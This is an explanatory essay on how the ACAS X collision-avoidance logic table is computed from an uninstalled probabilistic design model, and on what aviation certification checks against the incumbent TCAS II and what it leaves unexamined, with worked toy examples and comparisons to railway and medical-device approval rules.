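# Certifying a decision policy computed from a model that is not installed: comparison with the incumbent system and direct assessment of the model

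## How a collision-avoidance table is computed from a model that is never installed

ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, is a family of systems that detect another aircraft on a collision course and work out how to avoid it. The software on board chooses instructions using a table of stored numbers. Once a second, it estimates where the two aircraft are and how fast each is climbing or descending, looks up the expected penalty for each option, and chooses the one with the lowest, which is usually to give no instruction. Engineers compute the table beforehand, on the ground, from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. The developer then gives the table to the avionics manufacturers and keeps the model.

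The stored numbers are called the *logic table*. The table supplies a *policy*, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the system can recognise. Engineers compute the table from the *design model*, a probabilistic model that includes costs. A regulator who approves ACAS X approves equipment that contains the table, but the reasons for the table's numbers are in the design model.

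### The older system, TCAS II

Regulators worldwide require large passenger and cargo aircraft to carry a collision-avoidance system. On most of them, this is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, now in version 7.1. TCAS II queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and, when one becomes a threat, issues a *resolution advisory* (RA), an instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

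Engineers wrote the TCAS logic by hand as a large set of rules. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the logic first extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and estimates the time to closest approach and how far apart they will be at that point. For example, an intruder three nautical miles away and closing at 360 knots is 30 seconds away. If both the time and the distance are small, an alert is needed. The logic then projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of a g, and selects the direction that gives more separation. Finally, it compares advisories of different strengths in that direction and selects the mildest one that gives the required separation.

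Each of these projections assumes a single future. Pilots and intruders can depart from it, so the designers added rules for noisy sensors, slow responses, and when to strengthen or reverse an advisory. These rules failed to prevent a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb, but the pilot descended on an air traffic controller's instruction. The other crew followed its TCAS advisory to descend, and the aircraft collided. According to Kochenderfer and his co-authors, reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the logic at the time did not allow a reversal in that situation. Engineers later changed the logic to handle that case.

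TCAS had become difficult to patch. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues first proposed the new approach in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010). They noted that nobody could any longer reconstruct the justification for some of the rules, and that a recent correction to one part of the logic had unexpectedly affected others. Traffic was also getting denser, and TCAS was alerting too often. Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote in 2012 that in some situations more than 80 per cent of its alerts came during normal procedures with no collision risk. The system also requires climb rates and hardware that small aircraft lack. At the start of the 2010s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began to back a successor. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been developing it with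 FAA money.

The successor had to replace TCAS, which already works. Earlier simulation studies, cited in the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), estimated that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both do and both crews respond. Engineers usually express such results using a proxy for collision, the *near mid-air collision* (NMAC), in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision, but counting NMACs lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. The *risk ratio* is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A system that removes seven-eighths of the NMACs has a risk ratio of 0.125, and a ratio above 1 means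 that the system causes more NMACs than it prevents.

MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, an overview from a computing centre in Massachusetts, lists four variants of the system: Xa for commercial planes, Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small unmanned aircraft, and Xr for helicopters and urban air mobility. ACAS Xa directly replaces TCAS II and chooses among the same vertical advisories. The other three serve aircraft that cannot climb or descend as quickly, so they use gentler vertical advisories and add instructions to turn.

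### The design model

The design model is a *Markov decision process*, a standard way since the 1950s to describe problems in which someone must act repeatedly without being sure of the consequences. It consists of a set of states, each describing everything the model represents about the situation; a set of actions; a transition probability T(s, a, s′) that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′ one step later; and a cost C(s, a) for taking action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

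For the vertical logic of ACAS X the state has five variables:

- the altitude of the intruder relative to one's own aircraft;
- one's own vertical rate;
- the intruder's vertical rate;
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, written τ (tau);
- the advisory in force, and how far the pilot has got in responding to it.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, give the details of an early prototype. They cut relative altitude into steps of 100 feet between −1,000 and +1,000, both vertical rates into steps of 250 feet per minute between −2,500 and +2,500, and τ into whole seconds from 0 to 40. With 23 possible advisory states that makes 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23, or about 8.7 million discrete states. Every further variable multiplies the total, which is why the whole horizontal geometry has to pass through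 the single number τ. (The turning logic of the unmanned variants does the reverse, and packs the vertical geometry into a time to loss of vertical separation.)

The transition probabilities rest on two main assumptions. The first is that an aircraft not following an advisory accelerates vertically at random, with each second's acceleration drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero. The prototype used a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. A real crew levelling off at an assigned altitude does not fly like that, but this deliberate simplification keeps the state small. The second assumption is that pilots respond to advisories after a random delay. In the more developed version of the prototype, a pilot who has received a first advisory begins to comply with probability 1/6 in each second, so the delay follows a geometric distribution and averages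 five seconds. For a later change of advisory, the probability is 1/4 and the average delay is three seconds.

The pilot delay shows how much such an assumption can affect the table. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos first ran the calculation with a delay of exactly five seconds, as TCAS assumes. The resulting policy never begins an advisory in the last five seconds before a possible collision, because the pilot could not react in time and the alert would add a penalty without preventing a collision. If the model includes some chance that the pilot reacts sooner, with the traffic unchanged, alerts in those final seconds become worthwhile.

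The costs make up the rest of the model. In the prototype, an NMAC costs 1, an alert 0.01, a reversal 0.01 and a strengthened advisory 0.009, with a tiny reward for every second without an alert. One NMAC therefore costs as much as a hundred alerts. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos in effect treat these values as somewhat arbitrary. They kept the cost of an alert low relative to that of a collision, then studied how safety and the alert rate changed as they varied the alert cost. A logic table is optimal only for the costs used to compute it, and those costs express a judgement about what pilots and controllers will tolerate, which cannot be derived from recorded traffic.

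### Working backwards from the collision

Given the model, *dynamic programming* finds the best action in every state. It starts at the end, where the outcome is known, and works back one step at a time. Write Jₖ(s) for the lowest expected cost obtainable from state *s* with *k* steps to go. Then

Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words: for each action, take its immediate cost, add the average of the costs of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and keep the smallest total. Since the costs with *k* − 1 steps to go are already in hand, nobody has to enumerate whole trajectories, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the encounter.

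*On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System* (Zou, Alexander and McDermid, 2016), from the University of York, uses a toy problem small enough to work through by hand. Two unmanned aircraft fly on a grid that represents a vertical plane. The controlled aircraft stays in column 0 and can level off, move up a row or move down a row. The other aircraft, the intruder, comes one column closer at every step. At each step it keeps its row with probability 0.5, moves one row up or one row down with probability 0.15 each, and moves two rows up or two rows down with probability 0.1 each. A collision occurs if both aircraft are in the same row when the intruder reaches column 0. The penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 100 for a manoeuvre, and the reward for levelling off is 50.

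One's own aircraft does not always move as commanded either. When commanded to move up, it does so with probability 0.7, stays in its row with probability 0.2 and moves down a row with probability 0.1. These probabilities are mirrored for a command to move down. Zou and his co-authors give no separate figures for levelling off, so we assume that the aircraft stays in its row with probability 0.7 and drifts up or down with probability 0.15 each.

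Now put the intruder one column away and in the same row, row 0. If the choice is to move up, the aircraft collide when both end in row 0 (0.2 × 0.5), both in row 1 (0.7 × 0.15) or both in row −1 (0.1 × 0.15). The sum is 0.22, and the expected cost is

100 + 0.22 × 10,000 = 2,300.

Moving down costs the same by symmetry. If the choice is to level off, the collision probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.395, and the expected cost is

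−50 + 0.395 × 10,000 = 3,900.

So the aircraft should manoeuvre, in either direction, and the value of this state is 2,300. (The assumed response to "level off" does not decide the matter. Manoeuvring wins as long as the aircraft holds its row more than about a quarter of the time.) The same sums for other positions of the intruder, ignoring the edges of the grid, complete the column:

| Intruder's row, one column away | Level off | Move up | Move down | Best action |
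|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same row | 3,900 | 2,300 | 2,300 | Up or down |
| One row above | 1,900 | 4,000 | 1,600 | Down |
| Two rows above | 875 | 1,350 | 450 | Down |
| Three rows above | 100 | 800 | 200 | Level off |

These entries, produced by one backward step, form a small logic table. The next step takes the lowest cost in each row of the table as the value of that state and repeats the calculation for an intruder two columns away. If the aircraft are level with each other at that distance, manoeuvring is still slightly better than levelling off, with a cost of 1,550 against 1,569. At three columns, levelling off is better, at 1,080 against 1,113. Yet if the intruder is one row above at that distance, it is still better to move down at once (854 against 901). When the intruder is level, there is no good reason yet to prefer up or down, and waiting one step will probably provide one.

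The full-size calculation has the same feature. Plots of the ACAS X prototype policy show a notch where the logic delays an alert against an intruder at nearly the same altitude. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that this surprised many people who had spent years on TCAS, because TCAS has no such delay. No one wrote a rule for the delay. It results from the probabilities and the costs, so an engineer who wants to know whether it is right has to examine those.

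Inspecting the table does not help answer that question. The table contains 2,300 and 3,900, but the 0.5 and 0.15 used to calculate them cannot be recovered from those entries. If real intruders behaved differently from the model, the entries would be wrong, but the table would look the same.

The prototype's table assumes that the aircraft approach head-on without turning. It takes up 263 megabytes, and a single processor core filled it in less than a minute. To handle three dimensions, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos separately computed the probability of each value of τ, given the horizontal range, the relative speed and its direction. The model for this second problem also uses random horizontal accelerations. The software on board then averages the stored costs over the likely values of τ. Splitting the problem this way reduced the storage from more than a terabyte to about 500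 megabytes.

### Reading the table in flight

The aircraft is rarely exactly on a grid point, so the software interpolates between the costs stored at neighbouring points and then uses the result to choose an advisory. It interpolates costs rather than advisories because there is no advisory halfway between "climb" and "descend".

The other complication is that the software does not know the state. Transponder altitudes come in coarse steps, and bearing measurements are poor. The tracking software therefore produces a *belief state*, a set of possible states with a probability attached to each. For every action it averages the stored costs with those probabilities as weights and chooses the action with the lowest average:

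choose the *a* that minimises Σ b(s) · J(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability of state *s*. The York numbers show why this beats acting on the single likeliest state. Suppose the sensors put the intruder three rows above with probability 0.6 and two rows above with probability 0.4. The likeliest state calls for level flight. But the averages are 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 875 = 410 for levelling off and 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 450 = 300 for moving down, so the aircraft should move down. TCAS works from single best estimates, with extra rules to allow for doubt.

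The method, QMDP, is an approximation that values each action as if all uncertainty about the state would vanish at the next step. It tends to do badly in problems where some actions are worth taking for the information they provide.

During the lookup, ACAS X also adds costs that are not in the table. Katz and colleagues mention costs that suppress descend advisories near the ground, and large ones that rule out an advisory incompatible with what the other aircraft has announced it will do. The policy an aircraft follows therefore depends on the logic table, the tracker and these added costs, so checking the table alone would cover most of the policy but not all of it.

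### The design model, the encounter model and the simulated pilot

People use "the model" to refer to several things when discussing ACAS X, and arguments about whether it has been validated become confused when the speakers mean different ones.

| | What it represents | Who builds it | What it is for | On the aircraft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design model | Random accelerations, pilot delay, costs | Lincoln Laboratory, for the FAA | Computing the logic table | No |
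| Encounter model | How pairs of aircraft fly when they come close, fitted to recorded traffic | Lincoln Laboratory, with FAA funding | Generating simulated encounters for tests | No |
| Pilot and sensor models in the simulator | When the simulated pilot reacts; how noisy the simulated measurements are | The team that runs the simulation | Playing out each test encounter | No |

The *encounter model* describes traffic in much more detail than the design model. The US version that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used was built from nine months of radar recordings. It starts each encounter from sixteen linked variables, such as airspace class, aircraft category, airspeed and acceleration, and then lets turn rates and vertical rates evolve together over time. The design model has none of this structure, so a simulation with the encounter model tests the table on traffic that violates the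 assumptions used to compute it. This gives the simulation some value as a test of the table, but it does not test the design model. Even if the encounter model matched the radar recordings perfectly, the Gaussian accelerations in the design model might not match them.

The simulated pilot is also separate from the pilot model used to compute the table. In one of their example encounters, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed the table for a pilot who responds after a random delay, then simulated it with a pilot who responds to first advisories in exactly five seconds and to later ones in exactly three. The simulator also has its own sensor, which reports range, bearing and altitude with errors, as the TCAS equipment would.

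Some of the design model's assumptions are installed on the aircraft, in the tracker. The tracker needs assumptions about how aircraft move and how sensors err to turn measurements into a belief state, and in the system that Kochenderfer and colleagues described in 2012, a probabilistic model of each feeds the state estimate. The on-board software in the 2011 prototype also uses the pilot-response probabilities, to infer from the aircraft's vertical rate whether the pilot has begun to comply. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that this inference may become unstable if real pilots behave in ways the response model cannot explain. The decision problem itself, with its transition probabilities between grid states and its costs, is not installed.

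Zou and colleagues describe the development loop that connects the models. Engineers write the design model and compute a table from it. They test the table in simulated encounters and count NMACs and unnecessary alerts. If the counts are too high, they revise the design model by hand, which is difficult because a bad simulation result does not show which assumption caused it. When the table outperforms TCAS, they accept the design model as a good one.

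## What the approval covers and what it leaves out

Once its developers are satisfied with it, the logic table goes through several approvals. A standards committee agrees on what the equipment must do. A regulator turns that agreement into an order for manufacturers and approves the installation on each type of aircraft. Operating rules then determine whether airlines may fly with the equipment.

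### From the standard to the aircraft

The approval chain starts with the *minimum operational performance standards* (MOPS), which RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe usually publish jointly. According to Katz and colleagues, the committees work by consensus and include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, system designers, and pilots' and controllers' unions.

RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (DO-385, 2018) fills 1,366 pages in two volumes. Volume I sets out the required performance and the bench tests that demonstrate it, including tests of the collision-avoidance logic. Volume II gives the algorithms in the Julia programming language. The European edition is EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (ED-256, 2018). EUROCAE describes Volume II as covering two onboard modules, one that tracks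 other aircraft and one that chooses the advisory.

Manufacturers must meet every provision of this text that lets ACAS X work with other equipment. Some of the other requirements only reflect how the developers built the system. A manufacturer may replace those if it provides evidence that its alternative performs equally well, so alternatives are judged on performance, as the table was.

The regulator then issues a *technical standard order* (TSO), which sets out how manufacturers should implement the MOPS, with any additions or deletions the regulator wants. The FAA's order for ACAS Xa is TSO-C219. A manufacturer also needs approval to install the unit on a particular aircraft type, and follows an advisory circular on airworthiness to get it. The circular for the older system, the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017), covers only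 equipment certified under the TCAS orders. Maggard (2023) reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation to an FAA workshop, that the agency was working on a replacement.

The last part of the approval chain is the operating rule, which in the United States makes equivalence to the incumbent, TCAS, a legal criterion as well as a convenient engineering one. Airlines must equip turbine-powered aeroplanes above 33,000 pounds with TCAS II or with a system "equivalent" to TCAS II version 7.0 or later. Maggard confirmed that this rule allows ACAS Xa.

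### Editions and legal status in 2026

The standard has changed twice since 2018. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* (2019) changed requirements and tests to correct problems found when manufacturers first implemented the system, and added material requested by the American and European regulators. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo Functionality* (2023), or ED-256A, merged those changes into the main text, along with proposals from early implementations and from work on the other ACAS X variants. EUROCAE lists ED-256A as the latest edition, and its RTCA counterpart is DO-385A.

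TSO-C219 took effect on 28 February 2020. Three and a half years later, Maggard reported that no one had applied for certification under it, although the FAA had stopped accepting new applications under the latest TCAS II order in March 2022. A revised order, TSO-C219a, was then in review.

Annex 10, Volume IV, of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) contains the key international standards, which member states agree to follow unless they declare an exemption. Amendment 91 introduced ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1. European law still required version 7.1 by name, so aircraft with ACAS Xa would have been barred from the airspace that law governs. *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), recommended changing the law, and the European Commission did so in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025), in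 force since March 2025. Turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or are allowed to carry more than 19 passengers must now have one of the two systems.

The European approval permits ACAS Xa but does not require it. During the consultation, someone asked EASA to make the system compulsory on new aircraft. EASA declined because the improvement over TCAS II had not been proven well enough to justify an obligation. It regarded the benefits as mainly operational, with some gain in safety.

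The European equipment standard came later still, in September 2025, when EASA's *ED Decision 2025/017/R* (2025) created ETSO-C219a. It covers both ACAS Xa and ACAS Xo, an added function for special operations such as parallel approaches. EASA had noted in its 2024 opinion that nobody had yet assessed Xo for use in European airspace. A manufacturer can therefore seek approval for equipment that includes Xo even though it still has not been assessed for that use.

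### The evidence that each part needs

For the software in the unit, regulators rely on DO-178C, the industry's standard for developing airborne software. Under this standard, developers must show that the code meets its requirements, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. TSO-C219 classifies an incorrect or missing RA as "hazardous" and a false RA as "major". Maggard explains that software must therefore meet Level B, the second-highest level, if its failure could cause an incorrect or missing RA without the crew knowing it had failed. The FAA accepts higher failure probabilities than usual at this level because pilots also look out for traffic and controllers keep aircraft apart.

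This classification came from experience with equipment that stops working. In 2006 an Embraer jet and a Boeing 737 collided head-on over Brazil. The Embraer's transponder and TCAS were off, which its pilots had not noticed, so neither aircraft received an advisory. The FAA later added the "missing RA" (resolution advisory) to its list of failures, defining it as an RA that does not occur or comes late when a threat is present.

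Read literally, that definition also covers an RA that comes late because the logic table specifies that timing. But DO-178C is a standard for checking software against its requirements, and the table is part of the requirements the manufacturer receives. A unit that reads the table correctly and alerts at the specified time meets those requirements, even if the alert is late. If the timing is wrong, the error is in the design model or its costs, and checking the code will not reveal it.

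EASA's *Certification Specifications for European Technical Standard Orders (CS-ETSO)* (2025) take the same approach. Manufacturers must develop software to a level that matches the worst failure it could cause, and EASA accepts the DO-178 family as the way to do so. Anyone who wants to use another method has to request a deviation.

Two other standards look relevant. DO-330 covers software tools whose output developers rely on, such as the solver that computes the table. DO-200B covers aeronautical data that passes through several suppliers before it reaches an aircraft, roughly as the table does. Neither Maggard nor the general requirements in EASA's specifications mention these standards. A plausible reason for omitting DO-330 is that the manufacturer, which applies for approval, never runs the solver. It remains unclear whether anyone has had to qualify the solver.

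SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, does discuss the table specifically in its 2019 note *ACAS Xa European acceptability framework*. It concluded that regulators could carry over their oversight and certification activities from TCAS II. The main difference it identified was that regulators should pay particular attention to whether the "common software elements" supplied by RTCA, meaning the table and its parameters, had been corrupted before loading.

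The table below lists the evidence for each part. "None named" means no requirement appears in the summaries of the standard by RTCA and EUROCAE, in Maggard's account of TSO-C219, or in EASA's general requirements.

| Part | Evidence | Who provides it | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design model | None named; the committees receive updates on the design | Design team | None named |
| Costs | None named; simulated collision risk and alert rates show their effect | Design team | None named |
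| Solver | None named | No one named | None named |
| Logic table | Simulation results before publication; bench tests of the logic and a check for corruption afterwards | Design team, then manufacturer | DO-385 and ED-256 for the bench tests; SESAR's note for the corruption check |
| Lookup code | Bench tests; development to DO-178C Level B | Manufacturer | DO-385 and ED-256; TSO-C219; CS-ETSO in Europe |
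| Tracker | Bench tests; development to DO-178C Level B | Manufacturer | DO-385 and ED-256; TSO-C219; CS-ETSO in Europe |
| Encounter model | None named; it generates the encounters behind the simulation results | Lincoln Laboratory; SESAR's partners for Europe | None named |

The formal requirements apply to the parts installed on the aircraft. How closely the design model, the costs and the solver are examined depends on what the committees chose to ask while the standard was being prepared.

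### An intact table can come from a poor model

When Kochenderfer and colleagues first proposed the method in 2010, they expected certification to cover more than it eventually did. If engineers used the computed logic only as a guide while writing rules by hand, certification would hardly change. If the computed logic went directly into the aircraft, as it later did, certification would still consist mainly of simulation studies and flight tests. But vetting the logic would require "more than just studying the logic that will be deployed", because engineers might not be able to understand it by reading it. The safety community would also need confidence that the methods used to generate it were sound.

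"Methods" could refer to dynamic programming alone, but the same report also expected people to vet the models. Kochenderfer and colleagues thought models of sensors, pilots and aircraft should be "straightforward to justify and vet within the safety community" because engineers can build them from operational data. This was part of their case for the new approach, since experts could argue about a few explicit assumptions instead of a mass of rules.

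SESAR's remark nine years later does not contradict the earlier report, because it concerns only what regulators should do about individual units once the standard exists. It does show that by the time a manufacturer applied for approval, the only remaining difference from TCAS was a check that the table was intact.

The York toy problem shows what such a check can and cannot find. With the intruder one column away in the same row, the table gives 2,300 for moving and 3,900 for levelling off. The lower number is better, so the aircraft should move. If a storage fault changes 3,900 to 1,900, the aircraft will wrongly level off. The faulty copy's *checksum*, a short number calculated from the whole file, will almost certainly differ from the original's, and the manufacturer will reject the copy.

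Now suppose that the copy is perfect, but real intruders are less steady than the model assumes. In the model, an intruder keeps its row half the time. Let real intruders keep their row with probability 0.25, move one row up or down with probability 0.25 each, and move two rows up or down with probability 0.125 each. One's own aircraft responds to commands as before. If it levels off, the probability of a collision is

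0.7 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.25,

and the expected cost is −50 + 0.25 × 10,000 = 2,450. If it moves up, the probability is

0.2 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.25,

and the expected cost is 100 + 0.25 × 10,000 = 2,600. Moving down costs the same. The aircraft should now level off, but the table still tells it to move. The checksum matches, because nothing has happened to the file.

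The wrong choice carries a small penalty in this example, 150 on a scale where a collision carries 10,000. In other states, the same error in the model could lead to a larger penalty or none.

Even if the model is sound and the file intact, the solver that computed the table could contain a programming error. To find it, someone would have to recompute the table from the same design model and costs, ideally with independently written software, and compare the results. EUROCAE's description of ED-256 mentions supplementary material without specifying it, and the algorithms it lists are those that run on the aircraft.

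The distinction would also matter after an accident. SESAR recommended that investigators learn how ACAS Xa decides to trigger alerts, and that their analysis tools show the parameters behind each decision, second by second. Such a tool could show that "descend" had the lowest cost at a given moment, but investigators would need the design model to find out why it did and whether it should have.

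### What the committees saw

The approval therefore seems less thorough than the development that preceded it. The design team regularly briefed the RTCA and EUROCAE committees on the design and its simulated safety and alert rates, and the committees had to reach consensus before publication. Katz and colleagues add that others in the field often evaluate such systems independently, and that the committees discuss those results too. The team spent 15 months on one period of tuning, alternating between simulation and changes to the logic.

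In Europe, SESAR's partners, among them Airbus, Honeywell and the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, carried out an independent evaluation of several successive versions of ACAS Xa, using 17 fast-time simulations and one real-time simulation with pilots. They looked for types of encounter in which a good overall result hid a problem, and studied what caused the worrying cases. Their results were favourable on the whole, and they sent a list of concerns to the FAA. An evaluator who works like this may well trace a bad advisory back to an assumption in the design model, even without setting out to examine it.

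Flight tests added evidence. Katz and colleagues report that the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major campaigns and used the data to update and validate its simulation tools. In a later evaluation, ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months, which led to adjustments in the tracker. For both the campaigns and the evaluation, Katz and colleagues describe corrections to the simulator, the alerts and the on-board software. They mention no change to the design model, although performance problems found in flight could have prompted one.

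SESAR tested one set of probabilities directly. Its partners fed recorded data to the tracker and examined its estimates and the uncertainty it reported for them. The estimates were more accurate than the raw surveillance data, but the tracker gave too small a range for where the intruder might be. SESAR accepted this on the grounds that the developers had tuned the threat logic with the tracker's accuracy in mind and that the system as a whole was unaffected. That may be a good engineering judgement, but it means the evaluators found a probabilistic component to be wrong and accepted it because of how the complete system performed.

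There is less evidence of scrutiny of the design model. Wayne Rosenkrans's article *ACAS X* (2014), in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reports a talk by Michael Castle, an engineer under contract to the FAA. According to the article, researchers had vetted the basic concepts in peer-reviewed papers for many years before the FAA began its formal research in 2009. That supports the method, but peer review of a concept does not establish that the particular accelerations or pilot delays in the model are right.

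Castle also explained that engineers could adjust the system's behaviour, for example by changing the relative penalties for an alert and an NMAC, or by modifying the dynamic model, which predicts how an encounter will develop. This complicates the vetting that Kochenderfer and colleagues had in mind. Once engineers alter a transition probability because the resulting table behaves better, it is no longer purely an estimate of what aircraft do. A comparison with radar recordings might then show a discrepancy that the engineers introduced deliberately, and a reviewer would need to know the reason before calling it a fault. Castle described this as something the team might do, and did not say how much of the model had been adjusted this way.

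Neither Katz and colleagues, SESAR, nor Rosenkrans describes a committee comparing the design model's accelerations or pilot delays with recorded behaviour. Committee members may have made such comparisons in working papers, and the regular updates on the design gave them the chance to ask. The public accounts establish that many competent people repeatedly examined what the table did and that their objections led to changes, but not that anyone had to show the design model was accurate before the standard could be published.

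## Choosing the yardstick: a reference system or an absolute target

The committees judged ACAS Xa mainly against TCAS II. This is *reference-system acceptance*, in which a new system passes if it adds no risk compared with an approved system already in use. The committees could instead have set a maximum collision rate, which would have been *absolute-target acceptance*. Under that approach, a new system passes if its risk stays below a stated figure, such as one fatal accident per billion hours of operation.

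### What the assessor has to know

In collision avoidance, the absolute figure is the product of three quantities:

collisions per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × probability that an encounter becomes an NMAC × probability that an NMAC is a collision

An absolute target requires a good estimate of all three. In a comparison, the assessor flies both systems through the same simulated encounters and needs only the ratio of their NMAC probabilities.

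Many errors cancel when a new system is compared with a reference system. Suppose an analyst assumes that aircraft come close once in 1,000 flight hours, but the true rate is three times as high. The estimated collision rate for each system will be a third of the true one, but the ratio between the two rates will not change, because both systems face the same traffic.

Other errors do not cancel. In an invented example, the old system has 100 NMACs in a million simulated encounters and the new one has 90, but the simulated pilots react faster than real pilots do. With realistic pilots, the old system, which alerts earlier, has 150 NMACs and the new one has 180. The same error was in both simulations, and it reversed the result. An assessor who relies on cancellation therefore has to argue that each doubtful assumption affects the two systems about equally.

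Even so, the absolute figure is much harder to establish. According to Katz and colleagues, jet airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and the world's jets fly more than 75 million hours a year. The industry would need about 1.95 billion flight hours without a collision, or about 26 years of the world's jet traffic, to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a new system achieves that rate.

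Simulation is quicker, but estimating a probability of one in a billion by plain sampling still takes billions of simulated encounters. Engineers can reduce this number by generating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting the estimate. Running more simulations reduces the statistical error but not any error in the assumed traffic.

With a comparison, the regulator also does not have to say how many collisions are acceptable. TCAS is in service with a known record, and the new system only has to match that record.

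The FAA's *Separation Standards Working Group Final Report* (2006) described both methods for a related problem, how far apart controllers must keep aircraft. The group, part of an advisory committee, thought comparison with a reference system was appropriate for incremental changes, but that the major changes planned for American airspace might require evaluation against a threshold. It also warned that any mathematical analysis needs a great deal of data to describe reality accurately, and that a lack of data had made past standards overly conservative.

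Data were especially poor on blunders, meaning gross deviations from the expected path. The evidence was mostly anecdotal, including for a monitoring system used on approaches to parallel runways, and that system's developers could neither validate nor challenge the performance the government required of it. The FAA group wanted research on the threshold method, particularly on a credible way to account for how people respond to rare events, which for most pilots include RAs.

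ACAS Xa is hard to place on this scale because it is an incremental change for the crew, who get the same advisories, but changes almost everything for the engineers who produce the logic. Choosing comparison with the incumbent system as the yardstick treats the crew's view as the one that counts.

### Conditions on the reference system

The two methods come from ICAO's *Manual on Airspace Planning Methodology for the Determination of Separation Minima* (1998), known as Doc 9689. Planners use it to decide how closely aircraft may follow or pass each other. They may justify a proposal by comparison if the reference system is itself safe and the proposal is sufficiently similar to it:

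- the separation minima are no smaller than in the reference system;
- communication and surveillance are no worse in accuracy, reliability, integrity and availability;
- aircraft do not fly at the minimum separation more often or for longer;
- navigation performance, including unusual errors, is no worse in its effect on collision risk.

A proposal to bring aircraft closer together fails the first requirement on the list, so its planners have to model the collision risk and compare it with a *target level of safety*. For en-route airspace, ICAO's usual target since 2000 has been 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour in each dimension (along the track, across it and vertically).

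In a 2010 working paper for South America, ICAO noted that collision risk models require specialists in statistics and mathematics, and considered an assessment using them justified only for major changes, such as redesigning a whole route network. For isolated new routes, the regional group used a qualitative evaluation.

A standards catalogue still listed the 1998 edition as current, but a revision has begun. In *Report of the IFATCA Representative*, Perks (2025) lists updating the guidance among the tasks of ICAO's separation panel, which he chairs. He had also written a paper for the panel on the manual's current and proposed structure.

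European law gives railways a similar choice. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013, a company that proposes a significant change can justify accepting a hazard by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. The company chooses among these principles, and the independent body that checks its work may not impose a different one.

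A railway reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval in the country that will introduce the change. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the new system. According to *Use of reference system*, a set of online study notes, the reference system's safety measures become requirements for the new system. Where the new system differs, the company must either show that it is at least as safe, using another reference system or one of the other two principles, or add safety measures.

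A 2015 amendment gives figures for explicit estimation. If a technical failure could lead directly to an accident that typically kills several people, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people, the figure is once in ten million operating hours.

The requirement that the old system would still qualify for approval prevents a company from comparing its new system with equipment that regulators tolerate only because it is already installed. TCAS II version 7.1 would meet this requirement in Europe, where the law still allows operators to choose it. Whether it would in the United States is debatable. The FAA no longer accepts new applications under its latest TCAS II order, but closing an order to applicants is not a finding that the equipment is unsafe.

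American medical-device law is more lenient about the reference but stricter about the technology. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device if it is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally marketed. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".

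A device cannot serve as a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. But the manufacturer does not have to prove that the predicate is safe by current standards. Some predicates were on sale before the device law of May 1976 and never had a premarket review. In 2023 draft guidance, the FDA recommended choosing predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

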